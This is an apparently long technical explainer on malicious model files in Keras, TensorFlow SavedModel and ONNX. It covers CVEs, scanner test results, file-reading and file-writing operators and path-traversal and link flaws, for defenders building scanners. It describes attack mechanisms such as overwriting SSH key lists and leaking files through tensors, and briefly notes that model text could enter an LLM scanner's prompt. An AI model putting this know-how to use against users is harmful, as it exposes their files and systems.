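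OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) concerns programs that rebuild a TorchModuleWrapper layer directly, outside the normal loading function. Its description lists 3.15.0 as vulnerable, but its version ranges list 3.15.0 as the first fixed release of the current series. Developers of such programs should turn safe mode on explicitly instead of relying on the default.

Many people don't use the current version of Keras. Digregorio and colleagues counted downloads for the three weeks after the release of Keras 3.9.0. That version had the most downloads, followed by two versions from 2023, 2.15.0 with 1.1 million and 2.13.1 with 900,000. Both belong to the Keras 2 series, which runs Lambda code from HDF5 files without any check. Download counts are a rough guide to the number of users because they include automated systems that install the same version repeatedly.

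### Denylists and allowlists for references

JFrog's *Keras model with Custom Layers calling malicious functions* describes how to check a file with a denylist. An analyst unpacks config.json, finds the Lambda layers, reads the module and name of each function those layers refer to, and looks for well-known dangerous names. This should produce few false positives, since a model has hardly any legitimate reason to start a command shell.

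A denylist is hard to make complete because its maintainer has to think of every function that could do harm with the right arguments. Python's standard library alone contains thousands of functions, and a user may have installed many other packages. A list of notorious system functions would not include Keras's download function, which has an ordinary name and belongs to a trusted package. The scanner also has to check references throughout the configuration, because the attack by Digregorio and colleagues used no Lambda layer and instead put a function where a layer should be.

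An allowlist avoids the need to predict attacks, but it has to be detailed enough. Keras 3.9 in effect had an allowlist of packages, which let the download function through. An allowlist of standard layer classes would have stopped that attack, but it would still let through StringLookup, TorchModuleWrapper and TFSMLayer, which are all standard classes. A good allowlist therefore also needs rules for the settings of certain layers. For example, a scanner could accept a StringLookup layer with a list of words and report one with a path. It should report TorchModuleWrapper and TFSMLayer whatever their settings, because the first contains a pickle and the second loads another model.

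An allowlist causes the most trouble for people who write harmless custom layers. Suppose a hospital researcher writes a layer that corrects the brightness of X-ray images and publishes the code as a Python package. Her .keras file contains only the layer's registered name and settings. When a user loads the file, Keras uses the code from the package, or stops with an error if the user doesn't have it. A scanner with an allowlist reports the model in either case because the layer's name isn't on the list, and it can't clear the layer by reading its code because the code isn't in the file.

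The researcher could try to rebuild her layer from standard ones, which may be slow or impossible, or accept that her model will carry a warning. A company that wants to use the model can review her package, pin the version it installs and add the layer to its own allowlist. That much work is reasonable for one model, but much less so for a public site with millions.

### A test of the scanners on the Hugging Face Hub

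Digregorio and colleagues tested whether the Hub's scanners could catch malicious files that got past the loader's own checks. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded six attacks, three against Keras and three against Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models. Each attack opened a command shell, and none was disguised. They ran the test several weeks after the flaws became public, so the scanner companies had some time to respond.

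For comparison, the test also included three more Keras models, each saved as a .keras file and as an HDF5 file: one with no Lambda layer, one with a Lambda layer that did nothing, and one with a Lambda layer that opened a shell. The malicious HDF5 file was identical to one of the six attack files, so the test covered 11 different files.

Four scanners examined them. ClamAV, a general malware scanner, found no issue in any file. Picklescan, which looks for dangerous pickles, labelled all 11 "not a pickle", although one of the Skops attacks was a pickle. That file's name ended in .skops, and Picklescan did detect the same content under some other extensions. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners gave more varied results:

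| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Hub's final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Lambda layer (.keras and HDF5) | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| Harmless Lambda layer (.keras and HDF5) | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer (.keras) | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer (HDF5, CVE-2025-9905) | no result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Function used as a layer (CVE-2025-1550) | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
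| Lambda layer that calls Keras's own functions (CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906) | Suspicious | stuck in queue | none |
| Two attacks in .skops format | No issue | not a model | Safe |
| Skops attack using a pickle | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Among the .keras files, Protect AI's scanner flagged the Lambda layer that did nothing and passed the one that opened a shell. JFrog's scanner gave both the same label, and its report on the harmless layer referred to malicious code that did not exist. JFrog says it extracts and analyses the code in these layers, but a rule that checks only for the word "Lambda" would have given the same results on these files.

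Protect AI's scanner also disagreed with JFrog's about CVE-2025-1550, detecting an attack that JFrog's missed. Protect AI had added rules after the flaw became public, and Hugging Face cited this CVE as an example when announcing them. JFrog had published its own analysis of a closely related attack, but its written procedure begins with Lambda layers. This file had none, which might explain the miss.

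Even Protect AI's success is hard to interpret, because its scanner reported the attack under a rule for layers that do not come from Keras. Going by that description, the rule would also match the hospital researcher's brightness layer. The test did not include a harmless custom layer, so it doesn't show whether the scanner would have treated one differently from the attack.

The test used only one or two files of each kind, too few to estimate either scanner's error rate, and the companies may have improved their rules since. But both scanners reported a harmless Lambda layer, and the Hub gave the same final label to the harmless layer and the malicious one.

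### What a warning on every Lambda layer is worth

A warning for every Lambda layer is still somewhat informative, because most harmless models have no Lambda layer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in 10,000 contains a malicious Lambda layer and that 2% of harmless models contain a harmless one. Among 10,000 models, the scanner will report the malicious one and about 200 harmless ones. A warning therefore raises the chance that a model is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200.

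That is a large change, and it is useful to someone who can choose another model. But for someone who needs one of the 201 models, the warning is wrong more than 99% of the time and doesn't help them tell the models apart. People who see many such warnings tend to stop reading them. Digregorio and colleagues raise this problem, known as alert fatigue, when discussing the Lambda results.

The absence of a warning can also mislead, since a scanner that looks only for Lambda layers would miss the attack that used a function as a layer. In a survey by the same researchers, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said that a hub with security scanners would make them more comfortable about loading one. Participants also saw two pieces of code that differed only in the safe mode setting. Forty-four worried about arbitrary code execution when safe mode was off, but only eight did when it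 was on. The sample was small and recruited through social media and personal contacts, but the difference is too large to be chance.

When a Lambda layer refers to an existing function, a scanner could make its warning more useful by printing the function's name and arguments, which are stored in the file as plain text. A user who sees that the layer calls keras.ops.clip with the limits 0 and 1 can dismiss the warning in seconds, and one who sees a download function with an unfamiliar web address knows not to load the file.

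## TensorFlow SavedModel: standard operators that read and write files

A SavedModel can read and write files without containing or referring to any Python code, because its graph can use TensorFlow's standard file operators just as it uses matrix multiplication. A scanner can find these operators by name, without the disassembler it needs for a Lambda layer's code. Scanning is still difficult because TensorFlow has many such operators and harmless models use some of them.

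Keras 3 recommends .keras files over SavedModel. But Palo Alto Networks says SavedModel is still the universal format for TensorFlow, and developers can also use it for programs written in JAX, another Google library for numerical computing. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites in spring 2026, of which 0.8% were TensorFlow or Keras files. They found 41 malicious models, none of them a SavedModel. Most evidence about attacks in this format comes from researchers' demonstrations.

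### The folder and its function library

A SavedModel is a folder with several parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| saved_model.pb | the computational graph, its functions and a list of entry points |
| variables/ | the weights, as a checkpoint (TensorFlow's format for storing the values of variables) |
| assets/ | other files the model needs, such as a vocabulary |
| fingerprint.pb | numbers that identify the saved model |
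| keras_metadata.pb | layer settings, including any Lambda code, if Keras 2 saved the model |

The graph in saved_model.pb is a list of nodes. Each node has a name, an operator, a list of the nodes that supply its inputs, and sometimes fixed settings. The image classifier that reads its category names from labels.txt would contain two nodes like these:

```
name: "label_path"   operator: Const      value: "labels.txt"
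name: "label_text"   operator: ReadFile   input: "label_path"
```

The first node holds a constant, and the second passes that constant to ReadFile. A scanner that decodes the file can detect both nodes and the connection between them.

In current versions of TensorFlow, however, most nodes are in a separate part of the graph called the function library, not in the main list. When a developer marks a Python function for inclusion in the model, TensorFlow runs the function once with placeholder inputs, records the operators it uses, and stores the recording in the library. The main list may then contain little more than the inputs and a node that calls the function by name. Functions in the library can also call each other.

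A scanner that reads only the main list will find a general call operator, such as StatefulPartitionedCall, and miss the ReadFile inside the function. JFrog's short script for listing a model's file operators has a similar gap, because it lists the operators in each entry point but doesn't follow calls from there into other functions. It also stops with an error at the first ReadFile or WriteFile it finds, because of a misnamed variable. The model file can also hold several graphs, for example one for training and one for making predictions. A scanner should read all of them, since the program that loads the model chooses which to use.

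### What runs during loading

When a program loads a SavedModel, TensorFlow does three things:

1. It decodes saved_model.pb and rebuilds the functions, without running most of them.
2. It fills the variables with the values from the checkpoint.
3. It runs the model's initialisers, which prepare anything the model needs before its first prediction.

A typical initialiser fills a lookup table from a vocabulary file in the assets folder, so a harmless text classifier may read a file during loading. The other functions run only when the program calls them, usually through an entry point called a signature, which has named inputs and outputs.

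A file operation runs with each prediction if it is in a function that computes predictions, or as soon as someone opens the model if it is in an initialiser. In *TensorFlow SavedModel saved_model_main_op Save/SaveV2 scanner differential PoC*, shiyamganesh demonstrated the second case with a model that created files during loading and then gave normal outputs. JFrog's load-time label and Palo Alto Networks' run-time label for the same operators can therefore both be right, for different models. A scanner can determine which label applies by tracing the functions that the initialisers call.

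TensorFlow skips an operator if nothing uses its result, unless the operator has side effects, such as writing to disk. A ReadFile with a suspicious path may therefore never run, but a scanner should still report it.

### TensorFlow's own position

TensorFlow's security document warns that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code." The warning covers loading an untrusted SavedModel, for which the document recommends a sandbox. It also says there are currently no good ways to detect malicious models.

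TensorFlow's developers therefore do not treat a model that reads private files as a vulnerability in TensorFlow. Keras users can update to a version that blocks a known attack, but no update blocks a graph that uses ReadFile, because the operator is working as intended. A company that checks only for outdated software will not detect such a graph.

A SavedModel graph can use only the operators in the user's copy of TensorFlow, whereas a pickle can call almost any Python function. In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2025) call SavedModel inherently more secure than pickle because it keeps a model's structure separate from its execution. But their own work supports TensorFlow's warning about how much the operators can do.

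### The rules for ReadFile and WriteFile

WriteFile creates or overwrites the file at a given path. Like Keras's download function, it runs no program but can replace a file that other software relies on. JFrog gives the example of a model that overwrites the list of keys accepted for SSH login. An attacker whose key is on the new list can log in and run anything that the user could.

Reading is usually less serious because the attacker also needs a way to get the contents back. Palo Alto Networks labels a model only suspicious if it has operators that read files and could leak data in combination with other techniques. The description of this category names ReadFile, but a stricter category, for operators that will execute code when the model runs, lists both ReadFile and WriteFile as examples. A user therefore can't tell from the descriptions alone which label a model with only a ReadFile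 will get.

Published scan results don't always show whether a scanner found an attack or ordinary file access. Palo Alto Networks' *alexanderkroner / MSI-Net* reports a November 2024 scan that labelled the model "unsafe" because of an operator that runs when the model is in use, but the public entry shows neither the operator nor its path. MSI-Net is a research model that predicts which parts of a picture people will look at, so it could have an ordinary reason to open an image file, and readers can't rule that out without the path.

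ModelScan uses a list of operators in its settings, but reports differ on what the list contains. In *ModelScan bypass*, EnigmaConsultant quotes the settings of version 0.8.8, which list only ReadFile and WriteFile, both with high severity. Ali and Case saw the same version report two further operators, RpcClient and RpcCall, which connect to another computer and call a function there.

The two accounts are compatible because ModelScan also reports any operator that is missing from tf.raw_ops, the TensorFlow module that gives direct access to standard operators. It rates these operators as medium severity. Nabeel and Starov list the remote-call operators under a separate, experimental package, so ModelScan probably reported them because they are missing from tf.raw_ops, and would have reported a harmless operator from another package in the same way. The warning doesn't show that ModelScan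 has a rule for network access, and a model that triggers no warning may still read or write the user's files.

### TensorAbuse: a search for other operators

In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined which other parts of TensorFlow an attacker could use. They call the attack TensorAbuse. An attacker can use a function for it only if the function persists in the saved model and can affect the host computer.

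Many functions fail the first condition. If a developer puts Python's print in a model's function, Python runs it while TensorFlow is recording the function, and the saved graph contains no trace of it. But TensorFlow's tf.print adds a graph operator that prints its message each time the model runs, on any machine. Anyone searching TensorFlow's functions has to separate these two kinds before considering what they can do.

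Zhu and colleagues developed one technique to find the persistent functions and another that used large language models to classify what the functions can do. In TensorFlow 2.15.0, they found 1,083 persistent functions with five main abilities. Some of these abilities, including accessing files and sending messages over a network, were hidden in functions with a different main purpose. The researchers used 20 of the functions to build five attack components and combined these into four complete attacks, which the scanners they tried did not detect.

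The 20 functions are less than 2% of the total, but that figure counts only the functions the researchers used, so it doesn't show that the others are harmless. Digregorio and colleagues describe the four attacks, all of which take effect when the model makes a prediction:

| Attack | What the model does | Ability it needs |
|---|---|---|
| File leak | reads a private file, such as an SSH key, and sends it to a server | read a file, send data |
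| IP exposure | contacts a server, which then knows the user's network address | send data |
| Code execution | creates a Python file that takes the place of a popular library | write a file |
| Shell access | adds a key to the user's SSH login list and sends the username to a server | write a file, send data |

In the code execution attack, the model only writes a file. Python runs that file outside TensorFlow when some program tries to import the library of that name, possibly days later and in a program unrelated to the model. The attack uses no operator that runs code, so a scanner that looks only for operators that start programs would miss it. A scanner could still find the operator that writes the file, and perhaps a path that ends in .py.

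Zhu and colleagues also proposed a detector. According to Ali and Case, it would parse the graph, find operators that an attacker could exploit, and check their parameters for suspicious values, especially file paths and network addresses. This combines a long denylist with an argument check. For the IP exposure attack, the network address is the only clue, because the model reads and writes no files.

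### An agent that searched TensorFlow's code

Nabeel and Starov, who work at Palo Alto Networks, did a similar search of TensorFlow 2.18.0 with an agent, a language model that chooses its own next steps and uses tools to carry them out. They gave it TensorFlow's source code and instructions about how TensorFlow saves functions. For each source file, the agent repeatedly planned a step, used a tool and read the result. It had four tools:

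- a tool that picks out functions which remain in a saved model
- a tool that judges whether such a function could read or write files, or send or receive data over a network
- a search of TensorFlow's official documentation, to establish a function's intended purpose
- a web search, for behaviour that users had described but the documentation had not

For each function it found, the agent wrote an explanation of the possible abuse and some example code. The code did not always work, which Nabeel and Starov put down to how rarely anyone uses these functions, so they recommend that a person check it. They published seven examples after checking them by hand:

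| Ability | Function | Ordinary purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2 | load training data |
| Read a file | InitializeTableFromTextFile | load a vocabulary |
| Write a file | SaveSlices | save tensors |
| Write a file | PrintV2 | print messages, on screen or to a file |
| Receive data | rpc_client | connect to another computer |
| Send data | rpc_call | call a function on that computer |
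| Send data | DebugIdentity | pass a tensor on while debugging |

The list overlaps with that of Zhu and colleagues, whose attacks also used FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2 and a later version of DebugIdentity. Nabeel and Starov don't cite the earlier work, so they may have confirmed part of it independently. They don't say how many functions the agent proposed or how many were wrong, so it's hard to judge how complete or reliable such a search is.

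Sending and receiving are also less separate than the table suggests. In the paper's code, rpc_client only sets up the connection, while rpc_call both sends a request and receives the reply. A scanner should treat sending and receiving as a single ability to use the network.

#### Would the demonstrations work on another machine?

The paper includes code for two attacks, one that sends a private file to a server and one that downloads a malicious program and saves it in the user's home folder. Both pass data through tf.py_function, which lets a graph call an ordinary Python function. TensorFlow saves only a node with a short label in the model, and the function itself stays in the memory of the program that built the model.

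A user who downloads the model loads it in a new process, which normally has no function under that label, so TensorFlow stops with an error when it reaches the node. In the first demonstration, the missing function iterates over the data and converts it to text to send. TensorFlow reads a dataset's files only when something iterates over the dataset, so the model would not open the private file. In the second, the missing function would run after the server replies and before the step that saves the program. In both cases the user would see the prediction fail, so the model would not work as a disguise either.

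As published, neither demonstration would work against someone who had only downloaded the model. They could work in the attacker's own process, where the model was created. Nabeel and Starov describe what would happen to a victim but don't report a test on a separate machine.

The broader warning holds without these two examples, because Digregorio and colleagues ran the four attacks by Zhu and colleagues in their own monitoring system and observed the harmful behaviour of each. The py_function node is also worth reporting in a scan. A model that contains one works elsewhere only if its users get the missing function separately, so few published models should have one, and a rule that flags it should cause few false positives.

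#### A second scan by a language model

Nabeel and Starov propose using a language model to examine files that have already passed an ordinary scanner. They suggest extracting the SavedModel's graph and instructing the language model to analyze it in three steps. It first identifies operators that could access files or the network, given their parameters. It then looks for suspicious sequences, such as an operator that lists a folder's contents, followed by one that reads a file and one that sends data. Finally, it judges whether the SavedModel is malicious and explains why.

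The sequence is useful evidence because a harmless model may well read a file but is much less likely to send the contents to an outside server. A scanner can find such sequences without a language model by checking whether the connections from each node that reads a file lead to a node that uses the network. A language model could also judge unfamiliar operators that are not yet on a list.

Like JFrog's procedure, the proposed scan starts by loading the model, which runs the initialisers, so it is not static unless the defender decodes saved_model.pb instead. The author of the scanned model also chooses the node names and any text stored in the graph, which would become part of the language model's instructions unless the scanner kept them separate. The paper gives no results for the scan on a collection of harmless and malicious models, so its error rate is unknown.

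### Why SaveV2 says nothing on its own

The obvious way to improve a scanner that lists only two operators is to add more. SaveV2 looks like a good candidate because it writes a checkpoint to a given path. Its counterpart, RestoreV2, reads one.

But TensorFlow itself adds both operators when it saves an ordinary model with weights, so that a program can later save the weights again or load new ones. Ali and Case tested Promptfoo's ModelAudit on the four TensorAbuse attacks. ModelAudit reported checkpoint operators in all four, but it gave the same findings for harmless models that contained those operators, so they did not count the reports as detections.

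Suppose a company has 1,000 SavedModels, all of which contain SaveV2 and one of which is malicious. A check for the presence of SaveV2 reports all 1,000, including the malicious one. The chance that a reported model is malicious is therefore still 1 in 1,000, the same as before the scan.

An argument check can do better by finding out where the path comes from. SaveV2's first input is the path for the checkpoint. In an ordinary model, the scanner can follow this input backwards:

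1. The path comes from an operator that adds a number, because TensorFlow can split a large checkpoint into several numbered files.
2. That operator gets its text from another one, which joins two pieces.
3. One piece is a fixed ending for temporary files.
4. The other is an argument of the function, which the program supplies when it saves the model.

The graph thus fixes the end of the file name but not the place where the file goes. Now suppose that another model has an extra SaveV2 in the function that computes its predictions, and that its path is a constant pointing to a folder in the user's home directory. The operator is the same, but the scanner can see several differences:

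| | Ordinary SaveV2 | Extra SaveV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | in the function for saving weights | in the function for predictions |
| Source of the path | the program that uses the model | a constant in the graph |
| When it writes | when the program saves the weights | with every prediction |
| Sensible result of the scan | no report | a report that includes the path |

The scanner has to check what the saving function does with the path, rather than exempt TensorFlow's own function by name, because whoever creates a model file chooses the names in it. It also has to check every SaveV2 in the model, because the ordinary one will be there whether or not there is another.

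### Fixed, supplied and computed paths

The same check works for ReadFile and the other file operators. The scanner should compare constant paths with a list of sensitive locations and also detect cloud storage addresses. TensorFlow's file operators accept some of these addresses, and writing to one sends data over the network. A path to a vocabulary file in the model's own assets folder is usually harmless, and the scanner can confirm that the file is there.

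The program often supplies the path, in which case the model's author has not chosen the file. JFrog gives the example of an input called arg0_0, but the scanner shouldn't rely on such a name. It has to check that the value comes from outside the model, because one function in the library can pass a constant to another, and inside the second function that constant looks like any other argument.

A supplied path can also be dangerous when an untrusted user chooses it. Suppose a company's website runs an image classifier that takes the path of an image as input. If the website passes on whatever visitors type, a visitor could enter the path of a private file. The classifier would probably fail to read that file as an image, but a model that returned text could reveal the file's contents. The fault lies in how the company uses the model, and the same model file would be safe in a program that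 chooses the paths itself.

The path can also be stored with the weights. TensorFlow's security document warns about models that build a path from a text variable, because the variable's value comes from the checkpoint. A scanner that reads only saved_model.pb will find the variable but not the path. It can look up the value in the variables folder, but then it has to rescan the model whenever someone replaces the weights, even if the graph stays the same.

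Checking the path argument fails when the model computes the path at run time. As with function names in Python bytecode, a scanner can join the constant pieces of the path but can't work out a piece that comes from outside the model file. The operator may then open a different file each time, and the scanner can't list them all.

A scanner can sometimes still establish part of the path. If a model always adds ".jpg" to a name from its input, it can open only files whose names end that way. A fixed beginning guarantees less, because a path that starts with "images/" can leave that folder if the rest contains "..", which means the parent folder. TensorFlow's text operators, combined with its loops and conditions, also allow calculations that no scanner could fully predict, for the same reason that no checker can be perfect for Python code.

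A scanner can identify the operators in a graph more reliably than the function calls in Python bytecode, because a node's operator is fixed in the file, while a Python function can build the name of another function as it runs. The exceptions are a few operators that accept another graph as data or call Python, and a scanner can report those wherever they occur. The scanner can therefore detect that a model is able to write files even if it can't determine the path, which the model may compute as it runs. It should report such a path as undetermined, not clean, so that someone can ask the author why the model needs to compute it.

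### Operators that don't come with TensorFlow

Developers can add their own operators to TensorFlow, for example to run an unusual calculation faster. The SavedModel contains only the operator's name, inputs and settings. The code is in a separate library, which the user has to install and load first. Without the library, TensorFlow doesn't recognise the operator and can't load the model.

Palo Alto Networks' allowlist rule reports every custom operator, because the operator's code could do anything and a scanner that has only the model folder can't read that code.

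Two of the company's scan results from June 2025 suggest what the rule flags in practice. Palo Alto Networks' *keras-io / TF_Decision_Trees* labels a model from a collection of Keras examples "suspicious" because it contains unknown operators. Google's library for decision trees in TensorFlow has its own operators, which probably explains the warning. Palo Alto Networks' *svnfs / trt_resnet50_keras* gives the same label to a model that, judging by its name, is a common image classifier converted with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running models faster. That conversion replaces parts of the graph with a special operator. Neither entry names the operators, so these explanations are guesses, but there is an obvious innocent reason for both models to contain unusual ones.

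A company that uses decision trees will want to accept their operators and still report all others. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules*, customers can't do this, because the rule either blocks all unknown operators or allows all of them. But they can choose a different setting for each "security group", a set of rules that they apply to a scan. The company could allow unknown operators in a group for its decision-tree models and keep the rule strict for everything else. Someone would still have to compare the operators in each decision-tree model with those in the library that the company has reviewed.

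## ONNX external data: file paths that depend on the disk

Unlike TensorFlow, which has ReadFile, ONNX has no standard operator for reading or writing files. But an ONNX model can keep its weights in separate files and give the loader their paths, and such a path can lead to a file unrelated to the model. A scanner can read every path in the model file, but which file the loader opens depends on what is on the disk.

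### The ONNX file and its separate weights

An ONNX file is a single Protocol Buffers message. Its graph has a list of nodes, much like a SavedModel's, and a list of tensors that hold the weights. ONNX calls these tensors initialisers. They are plain data, unlike the initialisers that TensorFlow runs during loading. Each tensor has a name, a shape and a number type, and normally contains the numbers themselves.

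Protocol Buffers limits a message to two gigabytes, which is too small for many models. mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction* gives the example of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model whose weights need at least 16 gigabytes. ONNX therefore lets any tensor keep its numbers in another file, as external data. sdpython's *External Data and Big Models* prints a harmless model with such a tensor. In simplified form, its entry looks like this:

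```
name: "Y"
shape: 4 x 4
type: 32-bit numbers
data_location: EXTERNAL
external_data:
  location: "an_onnx_model.onnx.data"
  offset: "0"
  length: "64"
```

ONNX's *External Data* defines four fields for these entries:

| Field | Meaning | Required |
|---|---|---|
| location | path of the data file, starting from the model's folder | yes |
| offset | position in that file where the tensor's bytes begin | no |
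| length | number of bytes to read | no |
| checksum | SHA-1 digest (a short fingerprint) of the data file | no |

The tensor in the example has 16 numbers of four bytes each, or 64 bytes in total. A scanner can calculate this size for every tensor and report any length that doesn't match the shape. It should also closely check any entry without a length, because the loader then reads to the end of the file.

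The checksum gives little protection. According to ONNX's source code, the Python loader reads this field but never compares it with the data file. Even if it did, an attacker could leave the field out. If loaders required a matching checksum, they would accept only data files whose contents the model's author already knew.

### How a private file becomes a tensor

To load an external tensor, the ONNX library joins the tensor's location to the path of the model's folder, opens the file at the resulting path and copies its bytes into the tensor. The library can't distinguish weights from other data, because almost any bytes can be read as numbers. HiddenLayer demonstrated this with a model containing a location that led to a file with a password in it. After loading the model, the researchers printed its tensors and found the password.

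At that point the user's program has read the user's own file, and nothing has left the computer. This works only if the attacker guessed the path correctly and the process had permission to read the file. The attacker still has to obtain the contents, either from the model's predictions or from a saved copy of the model, as with the Keras files that fill their weights from local files.

A comment in the source code of RTen, another program that runs ONNX models, warns that inference results can directly or indirectly return data from an external file (docs.rs, *rten 0.24.0*). After reading an external tensor, ONNX's loader marks it as an ordinary one and deletes the path. If the user then saves the model with its weights inside, the leak is hard to recognise, because a scan of the copy would find no suspicious path, only a tensor with unusual values. The attacker gets the data only if the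 predictions or a saved copy reach them.

### Checking a path

Suppose that Ana keeps a model in the folder /srv/models/cats. A program can check each location in four steps:

1. Reject the location if it is an absolute path, meaning one that starts from the top of the disk.
2. Join it to the base folder, /srv/models/cats.
3. Normalise the result, which means cancelling each ".." against the folder before it.
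4. Compare the result with the base folder and reject anything outside it.

These are the results for some invented locations:

| Location in the model file | Path after joining and normalising | Result |
|---|---|---|
| weights.data | /srv/models/cats/weights.data | accept |
| parts/weights.data | /srv/models/cats/parts/weights.data | accept |
| ../dogs/notes.txt | /srv/models/dogs/notes.txt | reject |
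| parts/../../dogs/notes.txt | /srv/models/dogs/notes.txt | reject |
| ../cats-old/notes.txt | /srv/models/cats-old/notes.txt | reject |
| /srv/private/notes.txt | none, because the path is absolute | reject |

Many programmers get the fifth row wrong. As text, "/srv/models/cats-old" begins with "/srv/models/cats", so a program that compares only the first characters will accept it. *Two Incomplete Fixes for a Path Traversal Vulnerability in ONNX (CVE-2026-27489)* (2026), an article by SecDim, a secure-programming training company, recommends code with this mistake. The program has to compare the paths folder by folder.

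All four steps work on text alone, so a static scanner can carry them out with a made-up base folder. It should apply the rules for both Windows and Linux paths, since the user may load the model on either system. It can also be stricter than the table and report every location that contains "..", even if the path ends up back inside the folder, because ONNX's definition of the location field forbids "..".

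RTen is even stricter and accepts only a plain file name in the model's own folder, with an extension that starts with "data" or "onnx_data". This rejects some harmless models, such as those with a subfolder for weights, but it also covers a case that the four steps miss. If Ana saves a model directly in her home folder, all her private files there count as inside the base folder, and a path can reach them without going up to a parent folder. Keeping each model in its own folder avoids this.

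A scanner also has to find every path. Besides the main list of weights, a tensor can be in a node's settings, in a smaller graph inside a node (for example, one branch of a condition) or in a function that the model defines. ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's program for running ONNX models, did not check the paths in sparse tensors, which store only their non-zero values, until *Validate sparse tensor external file paths* added a check in May 2026. Other nodes can also point to outside files, through mechanisms related to custom operators.

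### Two attempts to stop climbing paths

The first and simplest flaw is listed in the US National Vulnerability Database as *CVE-2022-25882*. ONNX versions before 1.13.0 accepted an external data location that used ".." to point outside the model's folder. The developers responded with a Python function that removed any dots and slashes from the start of the path.

HiddenLayer's *Path sanitization bypass leading to arbitrary read* (2024) explained why this was not enough. The function did not remove later dots, so a path could enter a subfolder and then climb out, as in the fourth row of the table. An attacker could ensure that the subfolder existed by supplying it with the model. The function also missed absolute Windows paths, which start with a drive letter. This second flaw, CVE-2024-27318, affected versions up to 1.15.0.

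ONNX's own rule that loaders should strip ".." from a path may have encouraged the first fix. Stripping turns a forbidden path into a different one, which the loader then opens. Rejecting the path is safer, and the user learns that something is wrong with the model.

HiddenLayer attributes the second flaw to the Python loader, which relied on its own weaker function even though the C++ check was adequate for these paths. The 2024 fix removed the Python function and made the loader use a C++ one. SecDim instead blames the C++ check, because it looked for ".." only at the start of the path. HiddenLayer's explanation fits better, because a comment in the code SecDim quotes describes that path as already normalised, in which case any ".." that leads outside would be at the start.

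That fix covered reading external data, but in July 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-51480* (2025) reported that a path containing `..` could still make ONNX 1.17.0 overwrite files when saving it.

A scanner can detect all of these attacks from the model file, whichever version of ONNX the user has, because the path traversal is visible in the location. The later flaws are not visible in the location.

### Symbolic links

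A symbolic link is a folder entry that contains the path of another file, and a program that opens the link normally gets that other file. Suppose Ana's model has the location weights.data, which is a symbolic link to /srv/private/notes.txt. The path passes all four steps because normalising processes it as text, without checking the disk. The loader then reads the private notes.

The ONNX developers had meant to prevent this. A comment in the C++ function said that it did not allow links. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026), the function rejected absolute paths and paths that climbed out of the folder, joined any other path to the folder, and then checked with the operating system whether the result was a regular file. That check followed links, so it examined the private notes, which are a regular file, instead of the link itself.

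Pedram Hayati found the same mistake while reviewing the 2024 fix, and his report became CVE-2026-27489. He recounts in SecDim's article that a contributor had pointed to a better approach in 2022, finding the file's real location after following any links. The C++ functions for this were introduced in C++17, but ONNX still used C++11.

An attacker doesn't need access to Ana's computer to put the link there. GitHub's *GHSA-3R9X-F23J-GC73* (2026) describes a compressed archive that contains a model and a link in place of the model's data file. When Ana unpacks the archive, her software creates the link. Downloading the two files separately from a website would normally be harmless, because a download copies a file's contents into a regular file.

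### Hard links

A hard link is a second name for a file already on the disk. Unlike a symbolic link, it contains no path, and neither name is the original. The only sign of a hard link is the file's link count, which is the number of names the file system records for it. GitHub's *GHSA-cmw6-hcpp-c6jp* (2026) describes how a hard link passed ONNX's checks because they did not include this count (CVE-2026-34446).

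The same advisory specifically warns about Hugging Face and says that one malicious model is enough to "silently steal secrets" from a victim. This seems exaggerated. An ordinary download can't create a second name for a file that Ana already has, so the attacker needs either access to her disk or an archive that she unpacks with a tool that allows hard links to existing files. The attacker would also still have to retrieve the file's contents. OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026) rates the attack as complex and gives it 4.7 out of 10, which is easier to defend.

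### Writing through a planted link

Symbolic links can also make ONNX write to the wrong file when it saves a model. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-49114*, an attacker who can write to the folder where a victim saves external data can put a link there in advance. ONNX then writes the weights into the file that the link points to, such as the victim's list of accepted SSH keys.

The demonstration added 40,000 bytes of weights to the end of a 33-byte text file and left the original text intact, although Corgea's *ONNX*, a copy of the original report, calls this overwriting. The code can also overwrite existing data, because it moves to the entry's offset, if there is one, before it writes. Ordinary weights would only corrupt a list of SSH keys, so an attacker would also need some control over the weights' values to add a working key.

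This flaw requires the most from the attacker, who must already have access to a folder on the victim's computer. That is realistic on a shared server, but the risk is lower for someone who downloads models to a private laptop.

### Why the severity scores differ

Version 1.21.0 of the ONNX library fixed all four flaws that involve links. GitHub and OSV published the first three around the start of April 2026, and NVD published the fourth in August.

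| Flaw | What leads outside the folder | Fixed in | Scores | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-25882 | a climbing path | 1.13.0 | 7.5 | a victim who loads the model |
| CVE-2024-27318 | a path that enters a folder, then climbs | after 1.15.0 | 5.5 and 7.5 | a victim who loads the model |
| CVE-2026-27489 | a symbolic link | 1.21.0 | 8.7 | a link on the victim's disk, for example from an archive |
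| CVE-2026-34447 | a symbolic link | 1.21.0 | 5.5 | a link on the victim's disk, for example from an archive |
| CVE-2026-34446 | a hard link | 1.21.0 | 4.7 | a hard link on the victim's disk |
| CVE-2026-49114 | a symbolic link, during saving | 1.21.0 | 6.8 and 7.1 | write access to the victim's folder |

CVE-2026-27489 and CVE-2026-34447 have the same cause in the same function, but the first scores 8.7 and the second 5.5. Part of the difference may come from the two entries using different versions of the scoring system. The entries also assume different attacks. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) assumes an attack over a network that requires no user action, which fits a service that automatically unpacks and loads whatever strangers upload. GitLab's lower score assumes a local attack that requires a user to act, as Ana does when she unpacks an archive.

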